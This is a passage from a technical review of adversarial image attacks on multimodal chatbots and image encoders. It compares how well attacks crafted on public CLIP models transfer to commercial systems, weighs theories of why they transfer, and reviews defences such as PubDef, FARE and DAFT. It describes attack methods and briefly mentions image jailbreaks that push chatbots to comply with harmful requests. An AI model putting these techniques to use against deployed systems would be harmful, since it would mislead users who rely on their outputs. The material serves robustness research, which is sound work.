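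The judges also differ. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the targets, to judge the newer ones. Both the target and the judge therefore changed between M-Attack's 98% on GPT-5 and its 40% on GPT-6 Astra. The way a target writes its descriptions may also affect the scores. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, four weak attacks scored 0% to 2% on nearly every model but 9% to 16% on Gemma 3, an open Google model, perhaps because its descriptions often match by chance.

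Nearly all the source images come from one collection, which the organisers of a 2017 competition assembled, and small samples from it give noisy results. Zhao and colleagues report 58%, 72% and 76% in different tables for what looks like the same setting of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, each from 100 pairs. With 1,000 pairs they got 61%, and the lead over M-Attack fell from 52 points to 29. The small samples may also be easier, since IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000 against the same six models.

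Companies can also update a model without changing its name. This has probably not distorted the 2026 comparisons much, because three teams measured M-Attack on GPT-5.4 and got 21.9%, 23.0% and 23.4%. This agreement suggests that the large differences between generations come from the services themselves, whatever their cause. None of these papers shows whether a company changed its model in response to a published attack.

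### Models that reason before answering

Step-by-step reasoning has so far hardly helped models resist these attacks, although it might let them notice that something in the picture doesn't fit. Yuan and colleagues tested the same three models with reasoning switched off and on, using 1,000 pairs. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
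|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4, 23.0 | 37.9, 38.8 | 44.5, 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2, 45.6 | 64.5, 66.7 | 76.8, 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8, 26.8 | 47.5, 45.4 | 50.8, 51.0 |

No difference exceeds four points, and the differences go in both directions. Earlier models behaved similarly, with M-Attack scoring 94% on OpenAI's o1 and 95% on GPT-4o. In a test on 100 pairs, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high lowered M-Attack's success only from 98% to 93%.

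Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the image encoder has produced misleading features. That explanation is less complete for o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. Sometimes o3 noticed a suspicious area and enlarged it, but still gave an answer close to the target image. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against o3 on 98% of images. Zooming may be a poor defence against this family of attacks because the attacker has optimised crops of the image as well as the whole. The models only had to describe the images, so the tests don't show how well a reasoning model would do if a user asked it to look for tampering.

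### One perturbation for many images

Perturbations computed for one image rarely work on others. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added M-Attack's perturbations to images other than the ones used to compute them, and the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 91.2% to 3.4%.

Their own attack, from January 2026, trains one perturbation for each target image, using 20 source images. Any picture can be the target, whereas X-Transfer's targeted version pulled images towards one of ten sentences. At each step, the attack compares the altered image with several crops of the target, including one centred on the region where the surrogate's attention is highest. It also gives more weight to the parts of the source image that already resemble the target. Training starts from a perturbation the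 team had prepared on many other targets. This starting point raised success on GPT-4o from 52.0% to 61.7%.

The team tested each perturbation on 30 new images, for 100 targets, with a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3. The attack succeeded 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on Claude. The best earlier universal method reached 38.0% on GPT-4o. Success on new images depends heavily on variety in the training images. With only two training images, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 95.0% of the time on those two but only 9.0% on new images.

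Most of these successes are probably loose matches. The average similarity over all the new images on GPT-4o was 0.27, so even if every failed attempt had scored zero, the successful ones would average only about 0.44. On the judge's scale in the study by Wang and colleagues, that score means a shared theme. The success rate would be considerably lower with the threshold of 0.5 that most other 2026 tests use.

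## Why perturbations transfer between differently trained models

Images altered on public CLIP encoders fool commercial models whose encoders are secret, so the commercial models must share some weaknesses with CLIP. Results on public encoders differ on how common shared weaknesses are. Inkawhich and colleagues found that images altered on CLIP models also fooled systems built on DINOv2 and SWAG, which surprised them because the three models are trained so differently. Pulfer and colleagues, however, found that images altered on one encoder rarely fooled another.

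### Two studies with opposite results

The two studies differ in almost every setting that affects transfer.

| | Inkawhich and colleagues | Pulfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Up to 16/255 per pixel value | Up to 8/255, typically about 2.6/255 |
| Surrogates | One to three | One |
| Method | Momentum and random resizing | Plain PGD |
| Encoders | CLIP, DINOv2, SWAG | 18 encoders trained on images alone, including DINOv2 |
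| Classification test | Breeds of cat and dog | Ten easy ImageNet classes |

The attack method explains much of the conflict. When Pulfer and colleagues allowed larger perturbations and replaced plain PGD with SIA, images made on iBOT fooled DINOv2 far more often. The number of surrogates matters less. Inkawhich and colleagues found that a single DINOv2 model worked almost as well against SWAG as the pair of CLIP models. The choice of task may also contribute, since similar breeds are easy to confuse.

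These settings can't explain why transfer depends so much on the pair of models, because Inkawhich and colleagues kept them the same for every pair. DINOv2's accuracy ranged from 3.2% to 70.3% depending on the surrogate. SWAG's accuracy was below 15% with every surrogate, and its own smaller version was hardly a better surrogate than the CLIP pair. The SWAG result may therefore mostly mean that SWAG is easy to fool at 16/255. The DINOv2 results are better evidence that some models share weaknesses that others lack.

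### Fragile patterns in the data

The best-known explanation of transfer puts the cause in the training data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, restate the definitions for a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change within the budget:

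$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the feature is useful but fragile.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to build artificial images that produced the same internal features as real photographs. These images look like noise to a person, but a new network trained only on them classified real photographs well. If these fragile patterns do predict the class, any network trained on similar photographs will tend to learn them, so an attacker who adds a cat's patterns to a picture of a dog will fool many networks at once.

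Li and colleagues tested whether the patterns are equally useful to networks trained by other methods. They extracted robust patterns from an adversarially trained classifier and fragile ones from an ordinary classifier, then trained new encoders on each set. The table shows the accuracy of a linear head on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as a percentage of the accuracy the same training method reaches with natural images.

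| Training method | Robust patterns | Fragile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (learning from labels) | 88.0 | 64.5 |
| Diffusion (removing noise from images) | 86.1 | 14.1 |
| Contrastive (matching two views of an image) | 77.5 | 7.4 |

The fragile patterns were nearly useless outside supervised learning. Li and colleagues conclude that these patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and report that adversarial examples hardly transfer between training methods. That conclusion fits the results of Pulfer and colleagues at small perturbation budgets, but not the transfer from CLIP to DINOv2. All the fragile patterns came from a supervised classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLIP and DINOv2 share fragile patterns of their own.

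A related explanation is that networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Three concepts in two dimensions can at best be spaced 120 degrees apart, giving each pair a cosine similarity of −0.5. Raising one concept by 1 then lowers the other two by 0.5 each, and an attacker can exploit this interference. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on artificial data in which PGD found roughly the perturbations expected from this geometry. Networks trained on similar data developed similar interference, which would explain transfer.

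*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the account to the 2019 findings by treating adversarial changes as interfering mixtures of useful patterns. The evidence from realistic networks is weaker because, although changing the amount of superposition changed robustness in toy models, nobody had a method for making the same change in a real network such as ResNet-18.

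### Similar features

Inkawhich and colleagues suspected that their three families of models had learned partly aligned features, and suggested extending earlier work on whether different networks learn the same things ("convergent learning"). In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further with the platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that increasingly capable models approach one shared representation of the world, whatever their design, data or type of input. If so, a perturbation that disrupts one capable model should increasingly disrupt the others.

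The evidence for convergence has since become less clear. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual similarity measures rise with network depth and width even when the networks are no more alike. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which compares each score with the scores obtained when the two models' inputs are paired at random. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

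*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures behind this contrast differ in both the scale and the property they compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the overall agreement when researchers apply it to the highest score across many layers, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

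Even a settled answer would explain little about adversarial examples, because these measures compare how two models arrange ordinary inputs. Two models could arrange those inputs identically yet respond differently to a slight change in the pixels. Similarity is also symmetrical, so it cannot by itself explain why images made on DINOv2 fooled SWAG far more often than images made on SWAG fooled DINOv2. Similar features may make transfer more likely, but the strength of the surrogate and the fragility of the target must also matter. Similar weights are an even less likely cause. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) reports that researchers who compared ImageNet models found that their weights were not alike.

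### A small shared subspace

Transferable perturbations may also lie in a small set of directions that many models share. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), perturbations that transferred between two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, spanned 25 dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this is about 3% of the dimensions available.

An overlap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Two randomly oriented subspaces of a 784-dimensional space share 25 dimensions only if their dimensions add up to 809, so each network would have to be vulnerable in about half of the dimensions. The calculation is only a guide, because the vulnerable regions of real networks are not exact subspaces.

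The same study also shows that transfer is not inevitable. On a modified version of MNIST, adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, though both learn the task and are easy to fool. The subspace also does not explain why the directions coincide. Fragile patterns in shared training data could be the cause.

### Changing the pixels or changing the features

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer depends on whether the attacker changes the input or a model's internal representation. A change to the input can affect many models because they all receive the same kind of input, but each model has its own internal representation, so a change made directly to one may not have a meaningful effect in another.

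Their mathematical case uses two networks that give identical outputs. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and w is the list of weights in the head. The second stores the features in another arrangement, Q⁻¹φ(x), and has a head Qᵀw that exactly compensates. Q can be any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. If the attacker adds δ to the input, both networks respond identically:

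$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot\left(Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)\right) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)$$

If the attacker instead adds a perturbation r directly to the features, the first network's output changes by w·r and the second's by w·(Qr). The two changes are equal for every r only if Q leaves the head's weights unchanged.

Suppose one network's features are (2, 1) and its head's weights are (1, 0), so its output is 2. A second network stores the same features in reverse order, as (1, 2), with weights (0, 1), and also outputs 2. Adding (−3, 0) to each network's features lowers the first network's output to −1 but leaves the second's at 2.

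For a random rotation, the perturbation's average effect on the second network is zero, and half of the time it moves the output in the opposite direction from the first network's. The typical size of the effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, where H is the number of features. This is 2.9% for the medium-sized DINOv2 model, which has 768 features.

The team then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different random starting weights. They used 20 images of one class to compute a single perturbation that made a network choose a specific other class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the ones attacked. Perturbations added to an internal layer worked on the attacked networks but rarely on others. Neither larger perturbations nor more surrogates (up to seven) helped. The earliest layer was a partial exception, perhaps because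 the networks had not yet diverged much there. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models, where changes to internal representations transferred only between closely aligned versions of one model.

The attacks on pretrained encoders are input-space attacks in Gupta and colleagues' terms, rather than representation-space attacks, because the attacker changes only the pixels, even though the loss compares features. Rotating the features would not stop these attacks. Rotating two feature vectors in the same way leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, so a perturbation that moves an image's features far from their original position in one encoder moves them equally far in a rotated copy.

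Where the attacker measures the loss seems to matter less than the attack method. In the test with iBOT, plain PGD transferred better when it attacked the output of a classification head than when it attacked the features, leaving MSN with 63.3% accuracy rather than 75.1%. With SIA, attacking the features worked slightly better, leaving MSN with 17.9% accuracy rather than 20.7%.

The theory does little to explain why perturbations transfer from CLIP to DINOv2, though. The proof covers networks that compute exactly the same function, and the ResNet-18 networks share their design and data. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

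The team developed this account to explain why two earlier teams could not transfer image jailbreaks, which are images that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Many chatbots pass the encoder's output through a small adapter before it reaches the language model. The team found that no two of the chatbots it compared represented images similarly after this step. In its view, an image therefore acts like a change to the chatbot's internal representation. That can't hold for every attack, because images made on CLIP do change what commercial models describe. A jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of response, which may depend more on the adapter's details.

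### Encoders adapted to one chatbot

Training an encoder further for one chatbot seems to separate it from other models more effectively. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks an encoder's patch features much as Pulfer and colleagues do. It computes perturbations on the encoders of two chatbots, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, and on three versions of CLIP. The table includes the standard CLIP and FARE, an adversarially trained version, and gives caption scores on the CIDEr scale, where higher scores mean better captions. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the attacks from CLIP and FARE on LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, and 16/255 for the other transfers.

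| Surrogate | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 115.5 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | not tested | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | not tested | 128.3 | 19.3 |

Perturbations from the two adapted encoders ruined captions in their own chatbots but had almost no effect elsewhere. Perturbations from standard CLIP also transferred poorly to the adapted encoders, lowering their chatbots' scores by about 5%. Small differences between rows mean little because the sets of test images differ.

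Mei and colleagues suggest that large models develop features specialised to their own design and data. They support this with a plot of patch features from the encoders of LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, which form three separate clusters. The plot is weak evidence, because a rotation of the features could produce the same clusters without changing which pixels matter. Their attack also used PGD without the techniques that usually help transfer, much like the main tests by Pulfer and colleagues.

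The results with FARE show that the adapted encoders still share weaknesses with CLIP. Perturbations made on FARE lowered mPLUG-Owl2's score by a third and Qwen-VL's by more than a quarter. An adversarially trained encoder is insensitive to many fragile patterns, so an attacker has to alter its features more deeply. Mei and colleagues tracked the features during the attack and found that perturbations made on FARE strongly displaced standard CLIP's features, while those made on CLIP hardly moved FARE's. This suggests refining the 2019 theory to distinguish fragile patterns specific to one model from those shared by many, with attacks on ordinary surrogates mainly exploiting the model-specific ones.

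### Attention to different parts of the image

An attack computed on an encoder can fail because the perturbation doesn't affect the target's encoder, or because it affects that encoder without changing the chatbot's answer. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of both failures in the parts of the image that models rely on. They selected the 20% of patches most important to each model, then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of patches in both selections by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 0.11.

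| Comparison | Overlap of top patches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and regions matching a caption | 0.223 | 0.325 |

LLaVA's overlap with either CLIP encoder was at chance level, but it agreed better with the regions that CLIP links to a written description of the image. Hiding those regions also removed more of the correct words from captions than hiding the same number of random patches. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate the perturbation there, and report better transfer to open and commercial chatbots. Their budget is an average over all pixels, so some pixels may change by more than the usual limit, which complicates comparisons.

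However, differences in attention can't be the main barrier to transfer. LLaVA uses a CLIP ViT-L encoder, and its attention matches the encoder's no better than chance. Yet Mei and colleagues reduced LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 3.7 by attacking the encoder alone. The mismatch probably matters more when the encoders differ and the attack is weaker to begin with.

### Whether a private encoder helps

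The explanations imply different defences. If fragile patterns in the data cause transfer, keeping the weights secret won't help an owner whose private encoder learned from similar images. The owner would have to change what the encoder learns, for example through adversarial training. Li and colleagues suggest using several training methods at once, since an encoder seems to learn different shortcuts from each.

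If encoders converge as they improve, attacks would transfer between them more easily, regardless of who owns them. In the commercial tests, OpenAI's models became harder to fool overall while Anthropic's mostly became easier, so there was no steady trend in that direction. A small shared subspace would be easier to defend, because training on a few well-chosen attacks could cover most of it. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude this from similarities among the perturbations they tested.

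Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility of a defence that shuffles a model's weights to make its representation unlike any other model's. This could stop a change made directly to the features, but if the shuffled network still computed the same function, it would do nothing against altered images. *AnchorRep* (2026) proposes representation repulsion, a defence for language models. An image version would likewise have to change how the encoder responds to pixels, because rearranging the same features would not be enough.

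The evidence on whether private or adapted encoders resist transferred perturbations is mixed. Full fine-tuning protected DINOv2 against perturbations from its public version, and mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL lost little performance under perturbations from standard CLIP. But all these tests used plain PGD. Commercial encoders are also private, yet the best 2026 attack succeeded about two thirds of the time against five recent commercial models. It used stronger methods, several surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. An adapted encoder probably stops a casual attacker who runs PGD on one public model, but gives much less protection against a determined one.

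Publishing an adversarially trained encoder can protect the systems that use it but also give attackers a better surrogate for attacking other systems. In an image-caption matching test, replacing CLIP with the adversarially trained FARE as the surrogate raised VEAttack's success rate against ALBEF, another image-text model, from 16.6% to 35.4%.

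## Defences trained on known attacks

A developer can turn a published attack into training data by running it on the training images, keeping the correct labels, and training the model on both the original and altered images. Standard adversarial training, which aims to withstand an attacker with the model's weights, has to recompute the altered images at every step. If the attacker has only public models, the developer can attack the same models in advance and train on the results, as Sitawarin and colleagues do in PubDef.

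### PubDef as a game

The attacker in this game chooses one of 24 public models and one of 11 attack algorithms. The target's owner doesn't know which of the 264 combinations to expect.

In the simplest version of the game, the owner trains a separate model against each attack and picks a model at random for every incoming image. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two attacks, and each model is 95% accurate against the attack it was trained on and 50% accurate against the other. If the owner picks each model with equal probability, accuracy is 72.5% against either attack. Sitawarin and colleagues solved a real case with four public models and PGD as the only algorithm. Accuracy was 73.0% when both sides used their optimal probabilities.

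A single model trained on all four attacks did much better, with accuracies between 90.4% and 96.3% against each of them. PubDef therefore trains one model with this loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(f_\theta(x), y\right) + \sum_{i} \pi_i\, L\left(f_\theta(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}), y\right)\right]$$

The first term covers the original image x with its label y. In the second, xᵢᵃᵈᵛ is the same image altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight on that attack. The altered images don't depend on the model's weights θ, so the owner can make them all before training starts.

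Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best weights πᵢ for this version of the game, so the team tried several rules of thumb. On CIFAR-10, drawing one attack at random at each step worked about as well as the other rules. On ImageNet, random drawing gave 58.6% accuracy under the worst attack, while giving more weight to the attacks with the highest recent losses gave 63.0%.

### One surrogate per training type

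Training against all 24 public models would take a lot of compute and is unnecessary. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a surrogate's training method matters more than its architecture. They sorted the models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value, adversarial training with a limit on the total size of the change (the ℓ2 norm), and training to cope with corruptions such as blur. PubDef uses one surrogate from each group, except in the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet versions, which use three surrogates because public ℓ2-trained models were hard to find for those datasets.

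On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst attack was 88.6% with all four surrogates. It fell to 56.9% without the corruption-trained surrogate and to 60.1% without the ℓ2-trained one. Leaving out the ordinary surrogate lowered it by only about five points. Using all 24 models improved robustness by about one point but lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount.

The choice of model within each group also matters. By default, the team picks the most robust public model in each robust group. Picking at random within the groups lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 88.6% to 77.3% on average, and ignoring the groups lowered it to 62.9%, which is worse than the best adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the team also replaced one surrogate after testing the defended model against attacks from every public model, so the test attacks had some influence on the training set.

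### Results against 264 attacks

The table gives accuracy in percent, first on ordinary images and then under the most damaging of the 264 attacks. The adversarially trained models are the best public ones with the same architecture as PubDef.

| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarially trained | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3, 0.0 | 85.3, 68.8 | 96.1, 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5, 0.0 | 68.8, 32.8 | 76.2, 50.8 |
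| ImageNet | 80.4, 0.0 | 63.0, 36.2 | 78.6, 63.0 |

PubDef trained on only three or four of these attacks, all of them PGD. Its accuracy against the worst of the other attacks was lower than against those it trained on, by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The small drop on CIFAR-100 is less impressive because accuracy there was only 52.6% even against the training attacks.

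The team also attacked the CIFAR-10 model with images made on three ensembles of four surrogates each. The most damaging ensemble left 91.7% accuracy, so none did as much damage as the best single surrogate. But these ensembles were small compared with those in later attacks, which have used up to 64 surrogates, and the team left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work.

### What PubDef does not stop

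An attacker with PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to zero with PGD. Query attacks are nearly as effective. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under the Square Attack, which uses the model's scores. In half of the rows, the model's owner adds random noise to each input, an existing defence against query attacks.

| Model | Noise | Ordinary images | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
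| Undefended | No | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Undefended | Yes | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| Adversarially trained | No | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| PubDef | No | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| PubDef | Yes | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef with noise is the most robust combination, but its lead here is less than a point. With half as much noise, the adversarially trained model was slightly ahead after 1,000 queries. Most of the robustness comes from the noise, which raises even the undefended model from 0.2% to 66.2%. The noise also cuts PubDef's lead over adversarial training on ordinary images from 10.8 points to 3.9.

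A determined attacker could also train a surrogate that the owner has never seen. All 264 attacks limit how much each pixel value can change, so the results don't cover stickers, rotations or other kinds of alteration.

### How similar the attacks are

The team argues that results on unseen attacks were good because transferable perturbations are alike, so a few examples cover most of the region they occupy. To check this, they measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations that different attacks produced for the same CIFAR-10 image. It averaged 0.24 among attacks made on ℓ2-trained surrogates, 0.23 among those made on surrogates trained with a limit on each pixel value, and 0.17 between the two groups. Among ordinary surrogates it was only 0.04, and the team acknowledges that similarity therefore doesn't explain why training on one ordinary model protects against attacks from eleven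 others.

A second test looked for a small shared subspace. In both adversarially trained groups, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among the perturbations for one image. Each group's four models and 11 algorithms gave only 44 perturbations per image, which can't span more than 44 directions even if they are unrelated, so comparing 15 with the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image exaggerates the result. The published plots cover only three images.

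Training on one surrogate at a time gives better evidence. A model trained only against the ℓ2-trained surrogate kept over 80% accuracy against attacks made on surrogates with a limit on each pixel value. Training against those surrogates gave little protection against attacks made on the ℓ2-trained one. Attacks from some surrogates therefore seem to cover most of what attacks from the others can do, which would explain why dropping the ℓ2-trained or corruption-trained surrogate does so much harm.

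### From one classifier to a shared encoder

PubDef protects ordinary classifiers. The ImageNet version is a ResNet-50, and CLIP appears only as one of the attacker's models on the two small datasets. PubDef doesn't carry over directly to a published encoder, because its loss requires the labels of one task and an encoder must also work on tasks its maker didn't anticipate. A more serious problem is that anyone can download a published encoder's weights, and PubDef has no resistance to an attacker who has them. A company that fully retrains a private copy of an encoder for one task could use PubDef on that copy if it kept the weights secret.

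Researchers who harden CLIP itself therefore go back to recomputing the attack against the current weights. They reduce the computation by briefly fine-tuning the pretrained encoder instead of training a new one.

### TeCoA and FARE

The two basic methods differ in what the attack tries to damage during training. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced, uses class names. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, write its loss as:

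$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(x', y) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos\left(f_\theta(x'),\ T(c_y)\right)\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(\cos\left(f_\theta(x'),\ T(c_k)\right)\right)}$$

Here x′ is the altered image, f is the image encoder, and T(cₖ) is the text encoder's output for "a photo of" followed by the name of class k. The attack raises this loss by moving the image's encoding away from that of the sentence for its correct class y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the image encoder while keeping the text encoder fixed.

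FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no text:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x'}\ \left\|f_\theta(x') - f_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

f_orig is the original CLIP encoder, which stays frozen. If it gives an image the features (3, 4) and the attack moves them to (0, 5), the loss is 9 + 1 = 10. Training pulls the features of the altered image back towards (3, 4).

TeCoA only requires each image's features to be closer to its own class name than to the others, so the features may otherwise move far from CLIP's originals. FARE keeps them close to the originals. This suits a shared encoder, because a head or chatbot built on the original features should still work when the owner swaps in the hardened version. FARE's formula also needs only an image encoder, while TeCoA needs a text encoder too, so a developer could in principle use FARE on DINOv2, which has no text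 encoder.

Waseda and colleagues measured the difference by running each method's attack on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. TeCoA's attack cut the average similarity between an image and its class name from 0.285 to 0.120, but the altered images still had a similarity of 0.597 to the originals. FARE's attack cut the similarity to the originals to 0.271. Training with TeCoA therefore exposes an encoder mostly to one kind of damage. This helps explain why TeCoA kept more accuracy under attack than FARE on ImageNet, the dataset used for training (32.8% against 20.0%), but was slightly behind on average over 16 other datasets.

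### The 2025 and 2026 successors

Most newer methods replace the class name with richer text. QT-AFT, by Waseda and colleagues, adds a second term to FARE's loss that keeps each altered image close to a 50-word caption written by another model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAFT, which also combines FARE's loss with captions. DAFT requires the altered image to match its own caption better than the most similar wrong caption in the batch. When the team used the least similar wrong caption instead, the task became too easy and accuracy under attack dropped from 38.9% to 0.2%.

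Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, noticed that images altered to mismatch "a photo of a dog" often still match a fuller description of a dog. Their method, SAFT, fine-tunes CLIP on images altered to mismatch five descriptions at once.

AdvFLYP (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Finetune Like You Pretrain*) also changes the training data, replacing labelled photographs with a million image-text pairs from the web. It applies CLIP's own training loss to the altered images. The full version also penalises shifts in the features and in the image-text matches. Penalising feature shifts alone raised ordinary accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% with almost no effect on robustness. Penalising shifts in the matches raised accuracy under attack from 34.9% to 37.4% but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

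The next table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets not used for fine-tuning. Each cell lists accuracy on ordinary images first, then on images attacked by someone who has the encoder's weights. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, except in the SAFT row, where it is PGD with 100 steps.

| New method and CLIP model | Budget | TeCoA | FARE | New method |
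|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT, ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 43.1, 26.0 | 58.7, 17.9 | 55.3, 35.4 |
| AdvFLYP, ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 51.4, 32.2 | 59.5, 21.0 | 55.8, 37.7 |
| DAFT, ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | 40.4, 26.9 | 58.3, 37.7 | 57.4, 38.9 |
| DAFT, ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 40.4, 16.5 | 58.3, 21.6 | 57.4, 23.0 |
| QT-AFT, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 43.3, 21.8 | 50.3, 22.4 | 51.6, 25.8 |
| QT-AFT, ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 46.2, 25.0 | 54.5, 25.5 | 57.2, 24.7 |

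Figures are comparable only within a row because the datasets and training images differ between studies. The gains over FARE are small at 2/255 and 4/255. They are large at 1/255, but at that level FARE loses little ordinary accuracy and gains less robustness than TeCoA.

QT-AFT is less robust than FARE on average on the larger CLIP model, but this average is misleading because the difference comes from a single two-class dataset of tumour slides. FARE scored exactly 48.0% on that dataset with and without an attack, as a model would if it gave the same answer every time. Without that dataset, QT-AFT has the higher average, at 24.3% compared with 23.5% for FARE.

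### How much protection is left

The original ViT-L/14 model averages 76.4% accuracy on ordinary images across the datasets in the DAFT study, but classifies no images correctly under attack at 2/255. Hardening it with DAFT raises accuracy under attack to 38.9% and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 19 points. Results also vary widely between tasks. Under attack at 4/255, the smaller QT-AFT model labelled 69.0% of images correctly on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but only 5.8% on car models and 2.3% on aircraft types. Specialised tasks like these are a common reason to put a custom head on an encoder.

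The training budgets are small compared with those in published transfer attacks, which often use 16/255. Protection fades quickly beyond the budget used in training. AdvFLYP trained at 1/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% at that budget to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. A transfer attack at 16/255 might still do less damage than these figures suggest, because the attacker lacks the hardened weights. In VEAttack's tests, perturbations made on standard CLIP barely moved FARE's features.

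Some reported robustness may also be an artefact of weak tests. TGA-ZSR (2024) trains the encoder to attend to the correct parts of an altered image. When Xing and colleagues tested it with a perturbation budget of 1/255, it kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. A gap like that usually indicates gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues, however, got 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same budget. The two evaluations used different training images and partly different test sets, but that hardly seems enough to explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters for SAFT, which builds on TGA-ZSR's loss. SAFT's accuracy fell far less, from 35.4% under PGD to 30.1% under AutoAttack, though an independent test would be useful.

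### A hardened encoder inside a chatbot

The DAFT team also put hardened encoders into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the chatbot, then attacked the whole system with full access to its weights. Caption scores are CIDEr values averaged over two datasets, and answer scores are the percentage correct, averaged over four.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, 2/255 | Answers, no attack | Answers, 2/255 |
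|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 55.3 | 2.5 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 43.0 | 26.1 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 29.0 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 30.1 |

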